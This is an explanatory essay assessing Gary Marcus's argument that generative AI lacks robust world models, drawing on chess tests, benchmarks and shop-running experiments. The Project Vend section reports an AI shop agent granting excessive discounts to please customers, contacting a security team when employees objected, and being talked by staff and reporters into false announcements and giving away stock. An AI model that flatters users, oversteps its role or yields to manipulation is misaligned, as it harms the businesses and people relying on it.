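# Gary Marcus's argument that generative AI fails to form robust models of the world

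## What Marcus means by a world model, and what he claims

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University, and one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI, the family of systems that produce text, images and video. He often writes with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university who studies how machines might represent common sense. Since 2019 the two have argued that these systems lack an internal model of the things they deal with, one that changes as those things change. They say that people, animals and ordinary software all have such models. Marcus made the argument most fully in his June 2025 Substack essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*.

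His main target is the large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train an LLM by feeding it stretches of text and having it assign a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the piece that came next and adjusts the network's numbers to make that piece slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, developers usually train the network further to follow instructions. No one enters a table of people, places or objects at any point.

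Some researchers think the network ends up with a model of the world anyway. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues, in a passage quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text well is learning about the world behind it. Marcus thinks this mostly does not happen.

### The definition and its examples

Marcus defines a world model as a system's internal record of certain entities in one part of the world, and the record has to be "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date)". He also calls this a "cognitive model". The record is persistent if it outlasts the sentence or glance that produced it, and stable if the same question gets the same answer until something relevant changes.

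One of his examples, taken from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, is an ant that navigates by dead reckoning. As it wanders, the ant keeps a running estimate of its position, so it can head directly home from wherever it ends up. Another example is Turochamp, the chess program that Alan Turing wrote in the late 1940s, before he had a machine to run it on. The program centred on a record of the board that changed after every move. This record is an explicit representation, meaning a data structure that a programmer can point to and read.

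The richest example is a scene from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's book *Farmer Boy*, which Marcus and Davis discuss in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*. Nine-year-old Almanzo has found a wallet in the street and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps his pocket, shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it, then snatches the wallet and counts the money. Any reader can tell that Thompson didn't know of his loss before the boy spoke, although Wilder never says so. On Marcus and Davis's account, readers can do this because they keep a record of the characters, the wallet, who has it, and what has happened so far. The record has to cover beliefs as well as objects. Almanzo's question makes Thompson doubt that the wallet is in his pocket, so he slaps the pocket to check.

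In November 2018, Marcus and Davis gave this story to a leading question-answering model. It got two of four simple questions right and named Mr. Thompson as the person who found the wallet.

### From a children's story to a research programme

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) turned the idea into a plan for the field. He defined a cognitive model as consisting, at a minimum, of knowledge about some entities, their properties, and the times at which things happened to them. For example, a listener who hears that two books have been put on an empty shelf represents a shelf with two books, and changes the number to three on hearing that another has been added. Marcus tested GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, against this standard. Given a story in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". It correctly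 answered with a location, but Marcus concluded that it had no representation of individual things as they change over time. His central claim was that systems without detailed, structured internal models "will forever resemble GPT-2", right in some cases but unreliable in general. He doubted that more data would help.

The following year, a large group at Stanford University coined the term "foundation models" for big networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Marcus and Davis (2021) replied in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* with a list of seven things that a general intelligence needs, starting with a cognitive model. A household robot must keep track of what is in the house, and a system that reads a story must track where people and things are now and their whole history so far. By then the emphasis had moved somewhat from understanding to trust.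 Programmers can build a word processor on an operating system because the operating system stores and retrieves files with near-perfect reliability, and Marcus and Davis saw no reason to expect the same reliability from GPT-3.

Their remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or data structures. Part of the reasoning comes from an experiment Marcus published in 1998. He trained a small neural network to copy its input, using only even numbers in binary notation, all of which end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, it failed systematically. Given 1111, for example, it would return 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. A line of ordinary code that returns *x*, whatever *x* is, copies odd and even numbers correctly. Marcus told Leah Hoffmann in an interview, *'Not on the Best Path'*, that "approximating a function is not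 the same thing as learning a function".

Symbolic programs have the opposite weakness. They can apply a rule to cases nobody anticipated, but somebody has to write the rule, and the 2019 chapter rates classical AI "mediocre at best" at learning. Marcus therefore proposes a hybrid of the two approaches. *The Next Decade in AI* treats this hybrid architecture as only the start, and also calls for a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models. Marcus admitted that nobody knew how to make a machine work out the right cognitive model for a given situation by itself. Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025) describes him as favouring systems in which humans program some of the rules of the world.

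The standard objection to this plan is Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Marcus quotes at length. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years general methods with more computing power have beaten hand-built knowledge. Marcus answered that Sutton's successes came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. That answer was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because LLMs have since made general methods work on many open-ended tasks.

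In April 2026, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus claimed Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, as a vindication of his views. Leaked source code showed a 3,167-line component at its centre, consisting largely of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He called the product neurosymbolic and credited its success to that rather than to scale. He also repeated that neurosymbolic AI is just a starting point, with the knowledge, reasoning and world models of his 2020 plan still to come. This reading limits his criticism of LLMs, because if the software around an LLM can supply records and rules, a defect of the LLM alone need not be a defect of the product people use.

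### The argument step by step

Marcus does not number his premises, but the argument can be put like this:

1. Reliable thought about a changing world requires persistent, stable, updatable models of the things in it.
2. Engineers build LLMs without explicit models of this kind.
3. The errors that LLMs make show that training has not produced adequate implicit models either.
4. So nobody should fully trust an LLM.

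In premise 3, an implicit model would be information spread across the network's internal activity, which researchers would have to decode.

Premise 2 is about design, and hardly anyone disputes it. Marcus correctly points out that nobody can open an LLM and find where it stores everything about Mr. Thompson, or the procedure that updates that record. On its own, this is weak evidence that LLMs have no such record, because nobody can find one in a reader's brain either, and Marcus is confident that readers have one.

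Premise 1 is a theory of cognition and needs evidence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied it in the late 1980s, saying that "the world is its own best model" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). A robot that can look again has less need to remember, and the same is roughly true of an LLM that can reread a file. The ant example answers Brooks reasonably well, at least for cases where looking does not help, because an ant that cannot see its nest has to store information about the nest's location.

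The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the inference there is open to challenge. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed it roughly as the claim that GPT cannot model the world because it makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make, and anyone who could model the world would not make them. He objected that each generation of GPT solved more problems than the last, and that Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem that would defeat all future generations. An error is poor evidence about a network's design if a larger network of the same design stops making it.

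In a footnote to *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus considered the possibility that a network generates some internal model of its own. He replied that poor transfer to new circumstances undermines any strong claim that it does. His example was the video game Breakout. Neural networks had learned to play it at a superhuman level, but their performance fell drastically when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A person with a model of the game would adjust quickly. Such a test gives Marcus a better argument than a list of blunders because it shows whether a system still performs well after one thing changes.

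The conclusion is modest because it is only about full trust, and a system can fall well short of that and still be very useful.

### No model, a bad model, or a model that goes unused

When Marcus writes that LLMs "lack world models", he could mean that they have none, have inaccurate ones, or have models they do not use reliably. The essay shifts between these claims, which need different evidence.

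Inaccuracy is the easiest failing to establish and the least damaging. Someone who believes that Toronto lies north of Minneapolis still has a map of North America, though a mistaken one. Marcus allows that world models may be incomplete and partly wrong, as long as they are stable and trustworthy. An error therefore shows at most that a world model is inaccurate. Showing that a system has no world model takes a further argument, for instance that its answers change with the wording of the question in a way that no single model, however mistaken, would produce.

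Unreliable use is a separate problem. In a technical note, Marcus cites work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that LLMs can encode small sets of simple propositions faithfully but not decode them faithfully, so the output fails to reflect information that is in the network. Marcus suspects that the encoding will also fail once the propositions become numerous or complex.

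Marcus and Davis also have a rule that would narrow the difference between an unused model and no model. In *muddles about models*, his response to a study that decoded the positions of cities from an LLM, Marcus relayed Davis's test of whether the system uses those positions when asked for the distance between two cities. Marcus wrote that models that cannot serve such purposes are "scarcely worthy of the name". This is a reasonable requirement, but it is a choice about what to call a model, and someone who rejects it could describe the same result as a real model poorly connected to the output.

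The title of Marcus's 2025 essay makes a weaker, more defensible claim than the text does. A failure to induce *robust* models is compatible with fragile, partial ones. In the body he writes that LLMs never induce proper models of anything, which one good counterexample would refute. He mentions a candidate himself, a network that seems to track the board in the game Othello, and calls it the only solid result he has seen. He could partly defend his claim by arguing that such a model isn't "proper", but that word also makes the claim hard to test.

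### The rival definition

Other researchers use "world model" differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes the meaning as "surprisingly ambiguous", and lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the most exact rival definition in *General agents contain world models*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They describe an environment by its states, the actions available, and a transition function P, which gives the probability that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. They define a world model as any approximation of P whose error stays within a fixed bound, and distinguish it from representations of the current state alone.

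They go on to prove that a sufficiently capable agent must contain such a model. Suppose an agent can pursue chains of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Then its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. The option a competent agent pursues is evidence of which was more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give an estimate of the probabilities. For an event that happens half the time, an optimal agent that handles chains of 51 sub-goals yields an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability; with chains of 201, the estimate is within 0.05. The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules that the agent observes completely. *General Agents Contain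 World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of complete observation and also covers agents that act partly at random, for which the estimate is less accurate.

Marcus wrote in a footnote that the DeepMind paper "converges to a degree with the current argument", but his intuition is that such functions will not suffice for artificial general intelligence. He has in mind something closer to a physics engine, the part of a video game that keeps track of particular objects and their properties. He conceded that perhaps any sort of model would fit the definition if "state" were read broadly enough.

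His bookshelf example shows that a system can meet one definition without meeting the other. A function that receives "two books, add one" and returns "three books" predicts the next state perfectly, so it is a world model in DeepMind's sense. It fails Marcus's definition because it stores nothing, so it can't be used to find how many books are on the shelf unless someone supplies the current count. A database of addresses is the reverse case, since it is a persistent record of entities but predicts nothing.

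Quanta Magazine describes a messier case, in which researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model on routes through Manhattan. The model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points without having learned a coherent map of the streets. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed.

The DeepMind theorem supports premise 1 of Marcus's argument, in the predictive sense of "model", because it rules out Brooks's hope of general competence with no model at all. It also gives some reason to doubt premise 3, because the better LLM agents become at long chains of goals, the harder it is to maintain that they have no predictive model of their surroundings. This reason is not conclusive, since real environments do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem's bound also allows for the failures Marcus cares about most. For rare events the estimate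 can be wrong by a large multiple of the true probability, so an agent could be competent overall and still badly mistaken about unusual situations.

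## Errors collected from ordinary use, and what later models did with them

Marcus's third premise, that training leaves LLMs without adequate models of the world, rests largely on mistakes that he, his friends and his readers came across. The 2025 essay discusses about a dozen, including a drawing of a five-legged puppy and a subtraction that Claude got wrong. For most, he points to a record that the system should have had.

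ChatGPT described Marcus's friend Harry Shearer as a British actor and comedian. Shearer is American, and his Wikipedia page gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. The mistake may have come from his role as the English bassist in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. Marcus infers that ChatGPT has nothing like a database entry for Shearer and rebuilds its answer each time from scattered bits of text, so it can call him British one day and American the next, depending on small details of the context.

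The second case is a summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times that credited real authors with books they never wrote. Marcus does not name the chatbot responsible. He thinks it lacked a table linking authors to their books, which a program could easily get from the Library of Congress or Amazon.

Marcus ran the third test himself, playing tic-tac-toe against Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, with y's and z's in place of X's and O's. He won in four moves, but Grok did not recognize his three in a row and kept playing. He then beat it twice more, once in only three moves, which means it failed to block an obvious threat. According to Marcus, Grok did not properly track the board. But he reports no games with ordinary X's and O's, so it is unclear whether the new letters mattered or Grok 3 was simply bad at tic-tac-toe. He also acknowledged that other models, such as OpenAI's o3, might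 do better.

### Project Vend

The fourth case is easier to check because Anthropic published a long account of it. In early 2025, the company and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

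Marcus quoted a summary by Alex Vacca, who wrote that the shop lost money every day and that Claude rejected a 566% profit margin, gave away stock and claimed to wear business clothes. Marcus concluded that the system did not understand profits and had no model of itself, since it did not know that it had no body.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* supports most of Vacca's summary. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. On 1 April it announced that it would deliver products in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees objected it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic says that the business failed to make money and that its steepest financial drop came from buying a lot of metal cubes,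 but does not say that it lost money every day.

The discounts are probably the best evidence for Marcus, because Claudius's decision to end them did not become part of a persistent record. An employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

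Anthropic has other explanations. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so Claudius depended on notes it had written for itself. Anthropic also blamed the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and rules. Claudius had no customer database, for instance. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had also made it too willing to grant people's requests.

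The first two explanations are close to Marcus's own, since in both, Claudius lacked a reliable record. Helpfulness is a competing explanation, because a shopkeeper who knows exactly what a discount costs may still give it to please the customer.

Later runs provide evidence for both views. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic also added a customer database, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because the model and the software changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed, but Anthropic counted making the model follow procedures among the most effective changes. Marcus could reasonably take that as support, because those procedures are rules that humans wrote.

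The same phase also suggests that Claudius's eagerness to please was real. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model and whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Claudius could see its costs by then, so ignorance of them is a poor explanation for why it kept making such requests. Another incident fits Marcus's account better. During a vote on what to name the manager, a member of staff persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one name. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business.

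According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Andon Labs still went on to open AI-run premises. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna, the agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but had forgotten it, and had to be reminded of its own rules before it dismissed the employee. This is the same kind of failure as the returning discounts more than a year earlier.

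Losing money is much weaker evidence. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days, but plenty of cafés with human managers fail too. The losses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, are weak evidence for the same reason. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five real businesses, and all fifteen lost money, with twelve sales between them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, names the models as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's model made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent very little. Few human founders would be in profit after 77 hours either, particularly if they were forbidden to contact strangers to drum up business.

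Simulation is a better test of whether an agent can keep a business in order for a long time. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs found that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of deterioration. Because the models have tools for notes and reminders, a good result doesn't prove that the LLM keeps the record internally, but it does show that recent LLMs can use such a record over a long period, which Claudius could not do reliably in 2025.

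### What a collected error can establish

A single genuine error proves that a kind of failure occurs. ChatGPT got Harry Shearer's nationality wrong, for example, so it does not always get the nationality of well-known actors right.

Collected errors don't show how often a model fails, because people share the funny answers and forget the dull ones. If a chatbot answered a billion questions a day and got only one in ten thousand wrong, it would still make 100,000 errors daily. An essayist could find plenty of examples from that chatbot or from a much worse one. This is a problem for Marcus because his conclusion is about trust, and how far to trust a system depends largely on its error rate.

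The cause of an error is just as hard to determine. In Shearer's case, ChatGPT may have no stable record of him, a stable but wrong record, or a correct record that it failed to use. Asking about him a hundred times in different words would help distinguish these possibilities. If every answer were "British", that would suggest a wrong record, while a mixture of answers would suggest an unstable record or unreliable use of a correct one. Marcus says that the answers vary but gives no count.

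Some of the strange outputs are explained by what the user asked for. The journalist Sydney Freedberg asked Grok for a persuasive, passionate essay on the health benefits of being hit by a bus, and Grok wrote one. Marcus used a passage from it as his last example and attributed it to a lack of deep knowledge of biology, but a human humorist who knew that being hit by a bus is harmful could have written much the same thing.

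### The dispute over the track record

If such errors come from an ability the models lack, they should persist as models grow. Marcus and Davis published lists of questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and in 2022 Scott Alexander pointed out that later versions had quickly come to answer most of them correctly. He expected the flaws in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to be fixed in the same way.

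Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models, had gone away. He argued that the newer models had simply been trained on more data about how people use words, and that he and Davis could still easily make them fail. He offered to bet that they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

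Alexander declined, because he also expected them to find plenty. The bet would not have settled anything, since both sides predicted the same result.

Alexander's main reply to Marcus was that the failures of small networks are weak evidence about large ones. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called "irresponsible". On those figures, GPT-2 was a hundred thousand times smaller than a brain and GPT-3 a thousand times smaller, and GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. Alexander did not think this proved that a brain-sized GPT would reason like a person, and he gave his own theory of how world models develop about a 50% chance of being right. He objected that Marcus seemed to consider the question settled.

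Alexander also asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to GPT. She got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. Alexander thinks that human world models are themselves approximate, and that people's messy patterns of thought come close to the formal ideal when they work well. Adults fall short of it when they dream or don't concentrate. Even when awake, many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

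The experiment was very small, with one child and one short list of questions, which Marcus had chosen to probe GPT's weaknesses. Still, it weakens one step in his reasoning. Anyone who credits the child with a world model at 73% cannot deny one to GPT-3 merely because it scored 63%. The point about approximation weakens his argument less, since he already accepts that world models can be incomplete and partly wrong. He could reply that a child's mistakes have different causes from a network's, but he would need evidence about those causes, beyond a list of wrong answers.

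### What would count against Marcus's answer

Marcus is right that it proves little when later models correctly answer published examples, because once a question is on the internet, it can end up in the next model's training data along with the answer. But since somebody can always find another mistake, he can give the same reply no matter how many are fixed.

A fairer test would ask new questions, each several times in slightly different forms. A system with a stable model should give the same answer each time. If LLMs matched people on such a test without help from an outside database, it would be hard to argue that they still had the underlying fault. If they kept scoring well on single questions but failed when someone rephrased them, Marcus would have a good case.

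Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He suggested beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's as a standard. But a model could meet that standard by scoring well when asked each question once, so Marcus could still call its answers unstable unless the test also repeated and rephrased the questions.

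### Claude Code and the problem of refutation

Alexander also gave a 66% chance that the first artificial general intelligence would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning without a major shift towards the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus favours. In an April 2026 post on Claude Code, Marcus in effect says that this shift has begun. The leaked code uses if-then rules to match patterns, which is supposed to be the strength of LLMs, and Marcus takes this as a sign that Anthropic did not trust a pure LLM to do that job. He also counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Code Interpreter, which lets ChatGPT run programs, as neurosymbolic systems. He argues that any system that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of its work.

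Nearly every AI product is neurosymbolic under a definition that broad. Claudius had a checkout system and a note-keeping tool, both ordinary symbolic software, yet ten months earlier Marcus had attributed its failures to the LLM's lack of a world model. No product can count against the thesis if he credits the symbolic parts for successes and blames the LLM for failures.

Marcus has a partial defence, since he never promised that adding a few rules would be enough. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* discusses a hybrid system by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the alternative. This is better evidence than a leaked file because it compares two systems. However, Marcus admits that the hybrid was purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation needs.

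Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic parts, and not because of scaling, could be tested by varying the LLM and the software around it separately. Vending-Bench 2 varies only the LLM, since every model runs the same simulated business with the same kinds of tools. GPT-5.5 ended the year with $7,524 on average, and GPT-6 Astra with about twice as much. Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,018 and Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. The software around the models cannot explain those gains, so the models themselves improved, whether through scale or better training. To test the effect of Claude Code's software, someone would need to run the same LLM inside a much simpler program and measure how far its performance fell.

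## Controlled tests in games: chess and unfamiliar puzzles

In a game, researchers can calculate what share of a model's moves are mistakes, but they can't calculate an error rate from mistakes collected in ordinary use. Marcus made chess the main example of his 2025 essay. The rules of chess are fixed and explained on many websites, and the board has only 64 squares. An illegal move is also clearly an error, while people can disagree about whether a shopkeeper's discount was foolish.

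Marcus thinks LLMs get through the opening by memory because the common first moves recur throughout their training data. White has only 20 possible first moves, but by the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, so memory stops helping. He argues that LLMs then start to make illegal moves because they keep no record of the board. They can break rules that they state correctly. ChatGPT told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but in a game that a reader sent him, it made that move.

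### A pinned pawn

At Marcus's request, Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, tested o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In one position o3, playing White, chose exd7+, a move in which its pawn on the e-file would capture Black's knight on d7 and give check. The move was illegal because the pawn was pinned, meaning that it stood between the black queen and White's own king. Moving it would have left that king in check, which the rules forbid.

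o3 was right about the pawn, the knight and the check, so the mistake does not show that it had lost track of the whole board. It may have misplaced the queen or its own king, or it may have tracked every piece correctly but failed to account for what the capture would uncover.

Acher forced o3 into illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another, and saw "no apparent progress in chess" among general reasoning models. When OpenAI released GPT-5, he reported in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a four-move sequence led both the ordinary and the "Thinking" version to an illegal move. He called this a very specific example, though not a good sign. Because Acher was looking for sequences that would cause illegal moves, his results show that these models can fail early but not how often they do.

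Even a low rate of illegal moves can affect many games. In late 2026, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, listed 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves at high reasoning effort as legal. If errors are independent, the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row at that rate is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 0.82, so about 18% of 40-move games would contain an illegal move. The share is lower if the errors cluster in a few difficult games. Competent human players almost never make illegal moves, so Marcus is still right that LLMs are less dependable in this respect.

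### Legal chess from a model of 2023

The best counter-evidence predates Marcus's essay. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to continue text rather than hold a conversation. Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at about 1800 Elo and never attempted an illegal move. Elo is the standard chess rating, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in eleven games.

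Acher, who was sceptical, tested the model on a larger scale in *Debunking the Chessboard*. He gave it the heading of an imaginary world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, followed by the moves so far in ordinary chess notation, and let it continue the text. The model received no diagram or list of pieces. It played against Stockfish, a leading chess program, which Acher weakened to various levels.

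The model produced an illegal output in 16% of the 439 games, but this supports Marcus less than it first appears to, because most of these outputs were not illegal moves. By far the most common was "1-0", the notation for a win by White. The model nearly always produced it when playing Black, usually in a hopeless position, so it may have been resigning. In other games it left out which piece a pawn should become on reaching the far end of the board, or began to write a comment. Without these cases, 1.4% of games contained an illegal move.

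The games averaged 50 moves and the longest ran to 174. Acher had expected the model to have more trouble as games went on and positions became rarer, but he found no decline in its ability to move legally. He also started 73 games with ten random moves, which takes the game far from any known opening, and only two contained an illegal move. This model does not fit Marcus's explanation that LLMs rely on memorised games to play the opening and fail once those games no longer help.

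GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, did much worse. It made illegal moves in 32% of its 94 games against Stockfish, and these were real errors, not notation problems. Only 0.66% of its moves were illegal, but a small error rate per move again added up over whole games. Acher mainly suspected that training GPT-4 for conversation had damaged its chess, though he noted that OpenAI might also have trained the two models on different games.

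How the model is prompted also affects how well it plays. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that ChatGPT-3.5, playing in an ordinary conversation, could not find a legal move by move 8. In another conversational game, against Stockfish, it got stuck at move 14. When ChatGPT was sent the complete record of the game before each of its turns, it played legally for about 20 to 30 moves. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes similar work by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most effective tricks were showing it three examples and having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one.

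These results undermine the inference that a system that makes illegal moves has no model of the board. ChatGPT-3.5 made illegal moves in conversation, but the same network could play legally for much longer when it received the moves in another form. At least some of its failures therefore occurred because it did not use an ability it had.

These results do not show that the ability was robust. A player who follows the rules only when given the game as a neat list of moves has a fragile grasp of chess, and fragility is what Marcus alleges in the title of his essay. The 2023 post's claim that ChatGPT had "fully internalized" the rules goes too far. In one of the games it describes, ChatGPT was two queens and a rook ahead on move 33 and tried to capture its own queen. Acher was more careful, and thought the remaining errors suggested that even the best model was "not fully able to induce the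 rules".

### What different chess tests measure

A chess player must keep track of where the pieces are, work out which moves the rules allow, and choose a good one. Marcus's definition of a world model is mostly about the first skill, which researchers call state tracking. Many chess tests barely measure this skill because they show the model the current board.

The Lichess-based leaderboard is one of these. Before each move, it gives the model the position in two forms, along with the moves so far. An illegal move therefore means that the model misread the position or failed to derive the legal moves from it, so the 0.5% of illegal attempts by GPT-6 Astra are not evidence that it forgot the board. Written reasoning helps with this task because an LLM can use it to check, for example, whether a bishop's path is clear before moving the bishop. With reasoning switched off, 91.2% of GPT-5's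 first attempts were legal. At medium effort, 100% were, although over only 22 games.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) does not even require the model to work out the legal moves. At each turn the model can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It has no record of earlier turns and does not need to track anything. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose its moves at random. A model lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or took ten turns of conversation without moving.

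Models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games through such errors, and reasoning models lost 24.4% that way. These figures include every failure to follow the instructions, not just illegal moves, so they don't measure how often models lost track of the board. Reasoning models checkmated the random player in 45.4% of games, and the other models did so in 0.7%.

Changes to the set-up help show what went wrong. Scores count a win as 100%, a draw as 50% and a loss as zero. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% in the normal version. It scored 96.7% when it received the board and the legal moves automatically and only had to name a move, so much of its trouble had come from handling the requests. Removing the list of legal moves lowered the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's to 86.7%. With 30 games per version, small differences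 mean little, but Grok's fall is large enough to suggest that it needed help with the rules.

Kolasani and colleagues then tested the strongest models against a chess program with adjustable skill. They estimated o3's strength, at low effort, as 758 Elo on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player there. This rating measures how well o3 chose its moves. Marcus mentions that an Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, beat ChatGPT at chess. A defeat alone is also evidence about the quality of play, since many people who know exactly where all the pieces are still lose to weak programs.

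The quality of play has since risen. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rating of 2243 on the Lichess-based leaderboard, which corresponds to roughly 2130 in over-the-board chess and would make it a strong club player. The rating is based on only 13 games and has a margin of error of about 200 points either way. It is not comparable to o3's 758 because the two ratings come from different pools of players, a limitation described in the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, o3 has a rating of 1334.

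Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests only the choice of move. It gives the model 100 new positions, each as a line of text and each with a single best move according to Stockfish. In December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of them. Epoch AI also gave 20 puzzles each to five people, most rated between 1700 and 2400, who solved between 40% and 75%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, so these scores understate the human lead a little. The model score is a year old, and on the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated about 280 points above the best model from that time.

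### Counting the bishops at move 37

In 2023, Marcus proposed a direct test of whether ChatGPT tracks the state of a game. He conjectured that if someone played chess with it and stopped after, say, 37 moves, it could not reliably report how many white bishops were left on the board, nor could it explain what had happened to a pawn captured a few moves earlier. He allowed that the network might represent the state of the game in some form, but not one it could use to answer unexpected questions.

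Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, came close to running this test. They took 10,000 human games from Lichess, cut them off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked GPT-4o to write down the resulting position from the moves. To score an answer, they played four random moves that were legal in GPT-4o's position and checked whether the same moves were legal in the true position. They repeated this many times for each answer to estimate p₄, the probability that the moves were legal in the true position.

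The chance that four random moves from GPT-4o's version of the board were all legal on the real board, p₄, averaged about 0.6 for the shortest games (5 moves) and about 0.015 for the longest (50 moves). If every move has the same chance p of being legal on the real board, then p₄ = p⁴, so a single random move would be legal about 88% of the time after 5 moves and about 35% of the time after 50.

This supports Marcus's conjecture for GPT-4o, though not conclusively. Writing out a whole position is harder than counting bishops, and a model can misplace several pawns while still correctly tracking that both bishops are on the board. Harang and colleagues also note that a correct position is strong evidence of tracking, but a wrong one may come from the prompt's wording or trouble with the format. They add that asking for intermediate reasoning could change the results substantially.

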